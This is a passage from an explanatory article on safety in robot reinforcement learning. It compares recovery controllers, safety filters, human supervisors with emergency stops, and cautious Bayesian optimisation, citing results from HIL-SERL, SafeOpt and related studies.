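| Robot | Recoveries that succeeded | Reduction in falls | Reduction counting the recovery policy's own training |
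|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 97–100% | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 70–91% | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 97–100% | 21 times | 2.8 times |

Ant's recovery policy was weaker, and the other two methods that relied on it ended with more falls than plain PPO. The robot kept entering unsafe states, the recovery kept failing, and the learned policy never learned to avoid those states. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. *SafeExplorer* recommends measuring a recovery controller's success rate before task training starts, and rejecting a weak one.

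The last column of the table matters most for anyone who doesn't already have a recovery controller. On Ant, the reduction of only 2.0 times implies that the recovery policy fell about 18,000 times during its own training, against 866 falls in the training it protected. Reusing the controller spreads those falls across more tasks. But no one could let a physical robot fall 18,000 times, so such a policy would have to be trained in simulation, and its success rate would have to be measured again on hardware. Google's experience with its own trained recovery policy suggests that the rate could drop.

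### Taking the backup away

Yang compares the backup to training wheels, which normally come off. By the end of the energy-saving task, the A1 hardly used the backup. In the two-leg balance, however, the backup still controlled two steps out of three, so removing it would have meant running the robot in a way that nobody had tested.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with a safety filter, then run the physical robot without one. They leave it out because a filter on a real humanoid has to work from noisy estimates of where the robot and the obstacles are, and the robot has little computing time to spare. A policy that trains on noisy readings can learn actions that stay safe despite the noise.

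The policy has to learn not to need the filter. During training the program therefore subtracts points whenever the filter changes an action, with a larger deduction for a larger change. The researchers checked each part of this on a simpler problem, a simulated disc that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are the success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

| Protection in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
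|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The top two policies look equally good with the filter on, but the policy trained only with the filter fails in most layouts once it is removed, while the other still succeeds in most. The filter-only policy does even worse than the one trained with no protection, probably because training never penalized it for heading straight at an obstacle.

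The penalty was the main reason the policy could operate without the filter. With the filter removed, training with the penalty alone gave a success rate of 91.9%, compared with 92.7% for training with both. That difference was too small to be conclusive on 1,000 layouts, although it grew to about four percentage points when random disturbances pushed the disc. The filter mainly sped up learning and reduced collisions during training. Even for the best-prepared policy, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

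On hardware, the G1 steered around obstacles when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps, on which it caught its feet when running a policy trained without the method. These demonstrations show that the robot can run without a filter, but they do not include failure rates, so it is unclear how much safer a filter would make it.

### Keeping the same backup

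*Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) argues the opposite, that the same filter should run in both phases. It tests this in a two-player contest on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, where each Unitree Go2 quadruped tries to reach the other's end line. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The filter trains first, against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The task policy then trains with the filter in place.

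In theory, a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone, rules out only unsafe strategies. If neither player can do better by switching strategies in the filtered game, neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The learned filter is imperfect, and robots that used it still broke a safety rule in about 10% of simulated games.

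A policy has to learn to work with its filter. The experimenters added the finished filter to four kinds of policy that had trained without it. Safety improved by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed far below the 76.5% achieved by the policy trained with the filter. The newly filtered policies kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's corrections disrupted their play. In a version of the game with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter to one of these policies cut its win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and left its safety unchanged.

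The physical robot then played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender against a person. It achieved its goal in 70% of rounds in each role and broke a safety rule three times in the 20 rounds. That was the best overall record of the five methods, but ten rounds per role is a small sample. Eight violation-free rounds out of ten are compatible with a true violation-free rate of about 44% to 97%. A policy trained with CPO had no violations as defender because it wandered across the field and never got in the human's way.

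These results are good evidence against adding a filter only after training, but weaker evidence against removing one, because the comparison doesn't include the filter-trained policy running without its filter. In *CBF-RL*, that test distinguished two otherwise identical policies.

A backup policy introduced only at deployment can still help when the usual policy is failing anyway. In *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026), a simulated robot arm switched to a stronger policy when signals inside the usual policy's network indicated trouble. The stronger policy rescued 10.1% of the episodes that the usual one would have lost, about twice as many as when it took over at random moments for the same share of the time. However, the usual policy failed in 646 of 700 episodes, so the experiment gives little evidence about robots that already work well.

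### A permanent backup, tested both ways

*SafeExplorer* reports its main results for falls during training, but it treats the recovery policy as a permanent fallback. On Go1, the recovery policy still controlled about 5% of the steps after 16 million steps of training, and keeping it available limits the falls there.

The mathematics points the same way. Masking improves the return that the learned policy and the recovery policy earn together. What the learned policy would earn alone can differ by up to

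**2 × r_max × β / (1 − γ)²,**

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and β is the share of time, discounted like the reward, that the learned policy would spend outside the safe region if it ran alone. With γ = 0.99, this limit rules out nothing unless β is below 1%. During training nobody can observe β, because the recovery policy steps in each time.

The experimenters therefore also froze the finished policies and ran them with recovery switched off. On Ant, the learned policy had an average reward of 3,124 and 90 falls, while plain PPO had an average reward of 299 and 939 falls in the same test. On Go1, the learned policy earned less reward than it did with recovery on, so it still partly depended on recovery.

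### Testing the configuration that will run

Engineers need to test a policy trained with a safety filter in the configuration in which it will run, whether or not they keep the filter. If they remove it, results with the filter on are nearly worthless, as the pair of 99% policies shows. If they keep it, a test without it measures the robot in a configuration it won't normally use, and may count failures that the filter would have prevented.

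The configuration also includes the takeover threshold, which determines how often the learned policy is in control. Each of SafeExplorer's reductions in falls, for example, was measured with a particular size of safe region. An engineer who widens the region to get fewer interruptions has changed the system and needs new results.

A permanent backup will also be missing sometimes, for instance while its computer restarts. Suppose the filter drops out on 2% of trips, and take the simulated success rates from *CBF-RL* as an illustration. The policy that trained with the filter only would fail on

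**0.98 × 1.2% + 0.02 × 61.3% ≈ 2.4%**

of trips, twice the rate in its tests. The policy that also trained with the penalty would fail on about 1.1%, hardly more than before. So there is a reason to train a policy that can manage alone even when the plan is to keep the backup, and to test it in both states. The alternative is to halt the robot whenever the filter is down, which works only where halting is safe.

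## Human supervisors and the emergency stop

In many laboratories, the last backup controller is a person who stays near the robot while it trains, watches it, and resets the scene between episodes. When the policy does something wrong, that person takes over by *teleoperation*, steering the robot with a hand-held device. If that isn't enough, the person presses the emergency stop, a button that halts the machine whatever its software is doing.

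A person needs no model of the robot and no terminal safe set, and can recognise dangers that nobody thought to write down. But the supervisor has to see the failure coming, act in time and choose the right action:

**Pr(failure prevented) = Pr(seen) × Pr(in time, if seen) × Pr(right action, if in time).**

If the three factors are 98%, 95% and 97%, their product is about 90%, so about one dangerous moment in ten still ends in a failure. The formula also applies only when a supervisor is present, which is usually the case in training but often not in service.

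### A person who blocks and a program that copies the person

An early test of human supervision used Atari video games instead of robots. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human overseer check every frame and the action the learning program proposed. If the action looked catastrophic, the overseer blocked it and sent a safe one instead, and the program received a penalty. An action counted as catastrophic if the overseer considered it unacceptable even at the start of training, so nobody had to write a formula for danger.

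Nobody can watch a program for 100 million steps, so the person stopped after 4.5 hours. The researchers then trained a classifier, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's recorded decisions, and kept it in place from then on. They set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, which meant it also blocked some harmless actions.

Oversight worked when the catastrophes were simple. In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the program's own barriers. Programs with oversight caused no catastrophes in either game, while programs without it caused more than 10,000 in each. The Pong blocker also held back a program that had been rewarded in earlier training for entering the forbidden zone.

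Road Runner was harder, because the character can die in many ways. Deaths on the first level fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but did not stop. The program had found situations that the blocker misjudged. Training can push a policy towards such situations, much as it can favour slow falls that a tilt detector misses.

Saunders and colleagues also trained programs that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. These programs never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Once the program avoided the forbidden zone, it gradually forgot how bad the zone was and had to enter it again to relearn this. This is a good argument for leaving a blocker in place after training.

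The main obstacle was labour, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that the scheme would take years of human time for other Atari games. One reason is that training a blocker requires examples of danger, and a better policy produces fewer of them. If a blocker needs 1,000 examples and a person can check ten frames a second, collecting them takes under six hours at 0.005 deaths per frame but about 278 hours at 0.0001.

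### HIL-SERL step by step

On physical robots, the best-known system of this kind is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built for one or two robot arms. The person's corrections become training data:

1. The researchers choose cameras, usually on the robot's wrist and sometimes also beside the table, and crop the images to the part that matters.
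2. A person steers the arm through the task and marks about 200 images as successes and 1,000 as anything else, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images gives the reward, 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.
3. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. The policy starts to practise, sending ten commands a second. An operator watches with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. When the operator moves it, the operator's command replaces the policy's.
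5. The program stores the operator's steps twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience. The policy's steps go only into the second store. Every update draws half its data from each store, so corrections carry extra weight.
6. A script or a person resets the scene, and practice continues until the policy no longer needs corrections.

HIL-SERL's critic learns from the action the motors carried out and what followed, so it can use that step whether a person or the policy chose the action. The bias that *SafeExplorer* had to remove from PPO therefore does not arise in the same way.

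The operator is too slow to keep an arm from pressing a memory module into its slot too hard. A low-level controller does this instead. It runs 1,000 times a second and pulls the robot's hand towards the policy's target like a damped spring. Since a distant target would pull hard, the controller cuts the distance between hand and target to at most Δ. The force from the spring and damper is then at most

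**k_p × Δ + 2 × k_d × Δ × f,**

where k_p is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the number of control cycles per second. Take a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a Δ of 5 millimetres, as an illustration. The spring pulls with at most 10 newtons, while an uncut target 10 centimetres away would pull with 200. The second term covers the extreme case in which the error swings from one limit to the other within a single cycle. With a damping of 50 newton-seconds per metre it comes to 500 newtons, so the guaranteed ceiling is far above the force to expect in ordinary contact.

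This limit caps how hard the arm pushes but not where, so the arm can still sweep a glass off the table with a gentle push. In two fast tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, the policy commanded forces directly rather than setting a target position, so the controller had no distance to shorten.

### Success rates and the decline in corrections

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on every single task. The table compares its training time with the success rate of policies that only imitated people:

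| Task | HIL-SERL's training time | Success by imitation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Memory module into its slot | 1.5 hours | 29% |
| Solid-state drive into its slot | 1 hour | 79% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% |
| Cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% |
| Three steps of an IKEA shelf, each | 1 to 2 hours | 35–79% |
| Car dashboard, with two arms | 2 hours | 41% |
| Handing an object from arm to arm | 2.5 hours | 79% |
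| Timing belt onto pulleys, with two arms | 6 hours | 2% |
| Jenga block, with a whip | 1.25 hours | 8% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% |

For most tasks, the imitation policies had about as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The exceptions are the whip task, with 50 demonstrations, and the pan task, with 200, neither of which had corrections. A hundred successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%. Assembly of the complete IKEA shelf succeeded in all ten trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of about 26%.

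Luo and colleagues measured supervision as the share of time steps in an episode that the operator controlled. The operator's corrections were long at first but shortened to brief nudges, and the share fell to 0% by the end of training. Corrections were essential to learning some of the tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same learning method succeeded on every pan flip and 48% of memory module insertions, but never on the dashboard task.

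The operator is thus at least as much a teacher as a guard, so the 0% means that the operator saw nothing left to correct. The figure doesn't distinguish between nudging the arm towards the slot and keeping it from hitting a camera, so it doesn't show how many accidents the operator prevented.

Training the twelve policies took about 24 hours of robot time in total, with an operator on hand. Each one starts from scratch and does one task at one bench. Luo and colleagues did not test their method in unstructured environments.

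### Seeing the danger

Some failures are hard to see even for a supervisor who is watching the robot. A memory module that has narrowly missed its slot looks much like one that is seated. An earbud resting on its charging case looks properly inserted until the gripper lets go, and the gripper hides part of the slot. A supervisor in front of an arm may not see a colleague reaching in from behind it, and wear inside a gearbox is not visible at all.

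The other problem is that people who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as the hours pass, and successful training makes dangerous events rarer. A supervisor who has corrected nothing for an hour is probably less ready to intervene than one who corrected something a minute ago, so supervision may be weakest when the policy looks good enough to be left alone.

A laboratory can measure how often a supervisor misses faults. A colleague triggers harmless faults, such as a sudden slow drift towards a foam block, at random moments and counts how many the supervisor catches. If the supervisor catches 59 out of 59 faults, the true miss rate is probably below 5%. The faults should come late in a shift as well as at the beginning.

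### Reacting in time

The stopping distance is calculated as it was for the robot braking for a wall, except that the delay now includes the time a person takes to notice the danger, decide and press the button. At 0.5 metres per second with a total delay of 0.8 seconds, the robot travels 0.4 metres before it begins to brake. Braking at 2 m/s² adds about 6 centimetres. The total of about 46 centimetres is enough for an arm in the middle of a workbench to reach someone at its edge. A policy that sends ten commands a second issues eight more during the delay.

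A delay of 0.8 seconds is fairly optimistic. Someone waiting for a light with a finger on a button can respond in about a quarter of a second, but recognising an unexpected danger takes longer. Drivers surprised by an obstacle commonly need more than a second to brake. If the total delay is 1.5 seconds, the robot covers 0.75 metres before braking. Staging faults at the actual site can measure the delay there, and as with a filter's delay, the relevant figure is the longest one measured.

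Reversing the calculation gives a speed limit. If the nearest person may be 0.2 metres from the arm and the delay is 0.8 seconds, the arm must not move faster than about 0.23 metres per second.

Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by slowing the games down for the human overseer. They also chose only catastrophes that one well-timed action could prevent. For example, the overseer could move the paddle up just before it entered the zone. Luo and colleagues judged live corrections impractical for the Jenga task, so they relied on 30 demonstrations instead. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure afterwards.

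A fall can't be slowed down either. Treat a humanoid as a weight on top of a rod of length l = 0.9 metres, tilted by 5 degrees and starting from rest. With no motor acting, its tilt grows roughly as

**5° × cosh(t / √(l/g)),**

where g is the acceleration of gravity and cosh is a function that grows almost exponentially. The tilt reaches 30 degrees after about 0.75 seconds. Smith and colleagues had already ended an episode by that point, and the supervisor with a delay of 0.8 seconds has not yet acted. A person can lift a fallen robot or keep bystanders away from it, but an automatic controller has to catch the fall.

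### Correcting well

Even a timely correction can teach the robot the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues warn operators against long interventions that carry the task to its end, because these make the critic overestimate the value of the robot's situation. Suppose an arm keeps getting stuck beside a slot, and the operator always takes over and completes the insertion. In the data, success then usually follows being stuck, so the critic gives the stuck position a high value and training does little to steer the policy away from it. In Luo and colleagues' experience, the policy improves faster when the operator makes a specific correction and then lets the robot explore again.

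Other methods aim to learn from interventions even when the person steers poorly. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one, RLIF, that treats the moment a person takes over as a negative reward. The policy learns to avoid whatever led to the takeover, so the person's steering need not be nearly optimal. This relaxes the assumption that the supervisor steers well but relies more heavily on the supervisor intervening at the right times. A nervous supervisor who interrupts safe movements makes the robot avoid them, and an inattentive one leaves dangerous movements unpunished.

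Even a bad correction can be useful for training, because the critic learns from its failure, but it can injure a person in the robot's path. If a startled operator pushes the knob in the wrong direction, the arm moves towards that person, and only the low-level limits on force and speed still offer protection.

### Replacing the supervisor

Two systems from 2026 hand much of the operator's work to a program. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, start from the observation that most human corrections deal with a robot that is getting nowhere, not one that is in danger. Their program estimates the value V of the current situation, which rises towards 1 as the task nears completion, and expects V to grow by at least ε per step. It then calculates a risk score:

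**R = (1 − V) × sum of recent shortfalls below ε, with older ones counting less.**

If ε is 0.02 and V has stayed at 0.3 for five steps, the score is about 0.7 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.07, before the discount for age. If V has grown by 0.02 at every step, the score is zero. A separate network learns to predict this score. When the prediction passes a threshold, the program looks up a similar failure in its memory of earlier interventions and picks a good position that the robot reached after that failure. A recovery policy then steers the arm there.

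This score does not measure safety. An arm that moves quickly towards a slot with someone's finger in it is still making good progress, so no shortfall builds up. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that people are still needed for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

In October 2026, Lin and colleagues presented a successor that learns when to help while the policy is training. At each decision point, it chooses one of three controllers: the learning policy, a routine that steers back to a successful demonstration, or a *CodePolicy*, which combines ready-made movements into a sequence for the particular task. Using help lowers the program's score, so it helps only where the benefit outweighs the penalty. It also withholds help for short stretches to test how well the policy performs alone. On a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose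 from zero to 88%.

Both groups tested five tasks on one physical arm and ran HIL-SERL as a comparison:

| Test | Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| June 2026 | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| October 2026 | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| October 2026 | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| October 2026 | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.77% |

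The drop in human control is large in both tests, but the gain in success is less certain. The June test used only 100 episodes per method, so chance could explain the seven-point gain, and in October UniIntervene only equalled HIL-SERL. Figures from the two tests are not directly comparable because some of the tasks differ and HIL-SERL needed far more human control in October.

The 0.77% also needs to be read with care, because programs took over so often that 56% of all training steps were still under some form of assistance. When Lin and colleagues removed the CodePolicy, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tried, so the code was supplying some of the skill that an operator would otherwise provide, and somebody has to prepare that code for each task. Operators could take over as a safety override, and they did so mainly early in training, when the policy could still steer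 the arm into unsafe states.

A person who steers the robot 0.77% of the time steers for about 28 seconds in an hour of training. But nobody knows beforehand which 28 seconds, so somebody has to watch for the whole hour. A lower rate saves supervision time if one person can watch several robots. Suppose ten robots need help independently. If each needs it 14.6% of the time, two or more need it at the same moment 44% of the time. At 0.77%, this happens 0.26% of the time, or about nine seconds an hour. That may be acceptable for a stuck gripper, but when people are in danger, each robot needs its own automatic protection.

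### Practising only the difficult part

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, reduced supervision by limiting what the robot is allowed to explore. They started in September 2026 from a large pretrained policy that could already do most of a long task but kept failing at one or two points. They kept that policy fixed and trained a small additional policy to correct it only during the difficult part.

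A person first picks the difficult parts and writes a contract for each. Under the contract for picking up a LEGO brick, learning can change only how far the gripper opens, by at most half its range. An attempt succeeds if the robot lifts the brick 5 centimetres and holds it for a second. AI coding tools then write programs that determine when to switch the correction on, whether the attempt succeeded and how to put the brick back. People check the programs' outputs against labelled recordings.

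After 29 minutes of practice, a physical arm unplugged a cable and plugged it in elsewhere in 19 of 20 trials, up from 10. After 17 minutes of practice, a two-armed robot sorted 82% of its bricks within the time limit, up from 54%. On the hardest task, inserting two earbuds and closing their case, the rate of full success quadrupled. Su and colleagues report an overall rise from 32% to 61% for the two-armed robot, but these figures appear to average the earbud success rate with the share of bricks sorted.

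Nobody corrected the robot's movements during these runs. People still reset the scene when an earbud fell on the floor or had to come out of its case, and they checked the earbud labels because the automatic check was unreliable. The practice times leave out physical resets, so they understate how long a person has to be available.

The most useful part of this work for safety is the restriction on what the learned policy may change. A policy that can alter only the gripper's opening cannot learn to swing the arm at someone. It can still drop what it holds, and the fixed policy underneath can still do anything it did before, so the restriction limits only the risk that learning adds.

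### What the stop button does

The emergency stop is the supervisor's last resort, and relying on it assumes that the stopped machine is harmless. Machinery engineers distinguish two main ways of stopping. An *uncontrolled stop* cuts the power to the motors at once, and the machine's motion then depends on brakes, friction and gravity. A *controlled stop* keeps the motors powered while they bring the machine to rest. The power may then go off or stay on to hold the position, but an emergency stop normally has to end with the power off.

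An uncontrolled stop needs no working software, so a switch in the motor circuit still works when the learned policy, the safety filter or the computer itself is at fault. On many fixed arms, springs close the brakes as soon as the power fails, so the arm stops and holds its position. A controlled stop can be gentler and keep the arm on its planned path, but it depends on at least some of the electronics that may have caused the fault.

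Whether cutting the power is safe depends on what the robot is doing when someone presses the button:

| Situation | Power off at once | Controlled stop first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm moving through empty space | The brakes hold it after a short distance | It stops on its path |
| Gripper holding a heavy part | A gripper that needs power to grip drops the part | It can set the part down first |
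| Hand clamped between arm and table | The brakes may hold the arm where it is, with the hand still trapped | The arm may stop in the same place unless it is programmed to back away |
| Biped in mid-stride | It falls | It can come to a stand or kneel, if its controller still works |

The designer can choose a gripper that stays closed without power, for instance with a spring. But if the gripper has closed on somebody's finger, the spring keeps it closed, so stopping the robot does not release the person. Workers need a way to free a person without switching the faulty policy back on, such as a brake release that lets two people push the arm aside. They should practise this, because the released arm may drop under its own weight.

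### Robots that have to balance

A legged robot that stands by constantly adjusting its joints will fall if the emergency stop cuts its power, unless it is already lying or sitting down. A 60-kilogram humanoid releases roughly 500 joules when it falls over, about as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 5 metres. The supervisor may well press the button because somebody is close by, which is when a fall is most dangerous.

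An alternative to cutting power immediately is to let the robot stand still or kneel first. This can take a second or two, and a person whose sleeve is caught in the robot's knee has to wait that long. The robot also needs a working balance controller, correct sensor readings and enough free floor. If the emergency began with a fault in one of these, the robot may stagger under power instead of kneeling. Strauch and colleagues' robot learned to fall with less damage, but even that requires motors that still have power.

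A reasonable design combines both kinds of stop. The button starts a controlled stop that runs on separate, simple hardware, and a timer cuts the power if the robot hasn't settled within, say, two seconds. This limits how long a faulty robot can keep moving, but cutting the power may still make it fall. The engineer therefore has to keep people out of the area the robot could fall into, which extends at least the robot's height in every direction. A stop button on the robot's back is inside that area, so the supervisor needs one that works from a distance.

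If the radio link to a wireless stop button fails, the robot can't detect whether someone is pressing the button, so the usual rule is to stop whenever the signal disappears. This delays a wheeled robot by a few seconds, but a biped that stops by cutting its power will fall at every gap in the signal, and staff may be tempted to disable the rule.

ISO 25785-1, which the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting in 2025, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. It therefore applies to robots that balance on wheels as well as those that walk. Because the draft can change before publication, a supplier who claims to follow it should name the version.

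The buyer should also ask for a demonstration of the emergency stop, because a button that works on a standing robot may fail on a moving one. Testers can hang the robot from a slack overhead rope and press the button while it is walking, turning, carrying its heaviest load and climbing a stair. They should record how far the robot travels after each press, where its load lands and how long it stays powered. They should then repeat the test with the main computer switched off, because the button is also meant to work when that computer fails.

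## Where the training data come from

An emergency stop limits the damage after a trial goes wrong. Engineers can also make bad trials rarer by choosing where the robot's experience comes from. The robot can make cautious trials close to a controller that already works, learn from recordings of successes and failures, or practise in a simulator. All three avoid some dangerous exploration, but each requires the engineer to make assumptions about experience the robot did not gather.

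### Trying only settings that should be safe

Many robots run on a conventional controller with a few adjustable numbers, called *gains*. *Bayesian optimisation* is a way to find good gains in few trials. It fits a statistical model, usually a *Gaussian process*, to the results so far, then uses the model to predict how well each untested setting will perform and how uncertain that prediction is. The most informative trials are often far from the settings already tested, so ordinary Bayesian optimisation can put an unstable controller on the robot within the first few trials.

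Sui and colleagues proposed a cautious version, SafeOpt, in 2015. In the same year, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, adapted it for a flying robot. Their program tests a setting a only if

**μ(a) − β × σ(a) ≥ J_min,**

where J_min is the lowest acceptable performance and β controls how pessimistic the prediction is. Suppose J_min is 5 and β is 2. A setting with a predicted performance of 9 and an uncertainty of 1.5 has a pessimistic value of 6, so the program may test it. A setting with a prediction of 12 and an uncertainty of 4 has a pessimistic value of 4, so the program may not, although it expects better performance there.

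The program then tests the permitted setting with the largest uncertainty, choosing only from those that might be the best or whose results might show that further settings are safe. Each result reduces the uncertainty about nearby settings, so the permitted set grows outwards from the starting point.

The robot was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small helicopter with four rotors (a quadrotor). Two gains determined how strongly it reacted to its position error and to its speed in one horizontal direction. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and the program scored five seconds of flight. There were 10,000 possible combinations of gains, some of them certain to cause a crash. The starting gains were stable but performed poorly.

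In 30 trials, no setting fell below the threshold, and the drone ended up with a fast, smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with an unstable setting. The conditions were favourable because overhead cameras tracked the drone and separate controllers stabilised its other movements.

"Safe" in this experiment means only that performance stays above a threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that this will probably exclude unstable controllers, because an unstable drone scores badly over a long enough flight. But a drone that follows its path perfectly and hits a person standing in the way would still get a high score.

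SafeOpt also works best when tuning only a few parameters. With 100 possible values each, two gains give 10,000 combinations and twelve give 10²⁴. A neural network has thousands of weights, so SafeOpt is better suited to correcting a finished policy than to training one from scratch.

### A safe first setting and a limit on irregularity

The program can't find its first safe setting by itself, because before any trial the uncertainty is large everywhere and no setting passes the test. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026), a review, describes a known safe starting set as a key assumption of safe Bayesian optimisation. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proposes new uncertainty estimates, but its method still needs a safe start.

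An engineer usually has a safe starting setting, because the robot already runs on one. The safety threshold must be a little below the starting performance, or the program cannot classify any neighbouring setting as safe. The starting setting must also be safe under the conditions of the trials. Controller gains that were safe in still air may be unsafe beside an open window.

The second premise concerns the settings between those tested. Good results at two settings are weak evidence about the settings between them if performance can drop suddenly. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a controller multiplies the robot's error by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, an error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 and continues toward zero if a = 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 and continues without limit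 if a = 1.0001. Performance may thus be most irregular at the edge of stability, where reliable predictions matter most.

The safety theorem for SafeOpt excludes surprises of this kind by assumption. As *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) sets out, it requires limited measurement noise and a performance function whose *norm* is at most a known number B. The norm belongs to a family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains sums of smooth bumps centred on different settings. A function with tall peaks or rapid changes has a large norm. The number B then determines how pessimistic the program has to be:

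**β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(D/δ)).**

R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, δ is the accepted chance that a prediction interval fails somewhere, and D grows as the program collects data. If B is 10, β has to be more than 10.

### What happens when the bound is wrong

Berkenkamp and colleagues set β = 2 on the quadrotor instead of calculating it from a norm bound. Other groups have used fixed values of 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of used some such shortcut, which invalidates the theoretical guarantee.

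They measured the consequences on an artificial performance function. Because they had built the function themselves, they knew its norm, which was 10. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times from random safe starting points, with δ set to allow an unsafe trial in at most 1% of runs where the formula applied:

| How the program chose β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the formula, with B too low at 2.5 | 1,338 |
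| From the formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The theorem therefore holds when its premises are true, and underestimating B raised the share of unsafe runs to about 13%. These results come from one synthetic function, so 29% is not an estimate of how often real drones crash with β = 2. In a related test with 100 functions, the function left its predicted range in an average of 27% of data sets, but this share varied enormously between functions, so the shortcut may be harmless on one robot and dangerous on another. Berkenkamp and colleagues had also built into their model the assumption that small changes in the gains can cause large changes in performance, which made it more conservative.

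If B is very large, the program finds hardly any setting safe enough to test and stops exploring. It is also unclear what would count as very large. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a value for B. Engineers cannot adjust B by trial and error either, because those trials would already have to be safe. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice while they depend on this bound.

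### Replacing the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, uses two quantities that are easier to picture. L is the steepest slope the performance function can have, and E is the largest possible measurement error. After measuring a performance y, the program may test another setting if

**y − E − L × (distance to the other setting) ≥ J_min.**

With y = 8, E = 1, L = 20 and J_min = 5, the program may move by up to 0.1. If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, not just highly likely to be. But the engineer has to know L beforehand, because measuring it takes trials. In the example with the growing error, the slope over a long run is enormous near a = 1, so an L large enough to cover it would leave the program almost no room to move.

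Another answer is to estimate the norm from the robot's own results, as *PACSBO* (2024) proposed. Tokmak and colleagues developed this approach and proved that the resulting trials are safe under stated assumptions. At each step, their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the results so far, calculates their norms, and uses a value near the high end as B. In a check on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two of them.

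They then took policies trained in simulation, changed the simulated conditions (by adding wind, for example), and let the program learn a constant correction to the policy's commands. The program improved all six simulated systems without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when given a low guess for the norm, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when given a high one. On hardware, the program tuned two controller gains for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to balance, in 30 trials, all safe.

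The new premise is that the true performance function resembles the randomly generated ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes prior knowledge on an unknown function. Under their settings, with 99% confidence, all trials in a run are safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, a weaker guarantee than the clean results might suggest.

Measurement noise can break the guarantee too. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) shows that classic methods run unsafe trials when noise occasionally causes very large errors, as when a camera briefly loses track of a robot. The paper's method allows for such errors and safely tuned a controller for a Franka robot arm. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) extends safe tuning to groups of robots but still assumes the norm bound is known.

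An engineer who has a working controller and a few gains to tune is clearly better off with cautious trials than with ordinary optimisation. The stated probability of safety deserves less trust than the method, because it depends on a number the engineer has usually guessed.

### FARL: learning from staged failures

Cautious trials need a score that falls gradually as the robot nears danger. Many failures happen without such a decline, since a glass that the robot almost knocked over looks much like one that was never at risk. For tasks with such failures, Li, Lei and colleagues (*Failure-Aware RL*, 2026) recorded failures on purpose before training began. Their method, FARL, fine-tunes a robot arm that has already learned from demonstrations.

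In the offline phase, the program trains three components from recordings:

1. A task policy learns from demonstrations of the task.
2. A recovery policy learns from demonstrations of how to get away from a near-failure, such as pulling back from a wall.
3. A world model learns from both task demonstrations and recorded failures, so that it can predict whether a failure will occur.

The robot then practises. Before each action, the world model simulates the task policy for the next H steps and adds up the predicted failures:

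**C_H = E[c₀ + γ_risk c₁ + … + γ_risk^H c_H].**

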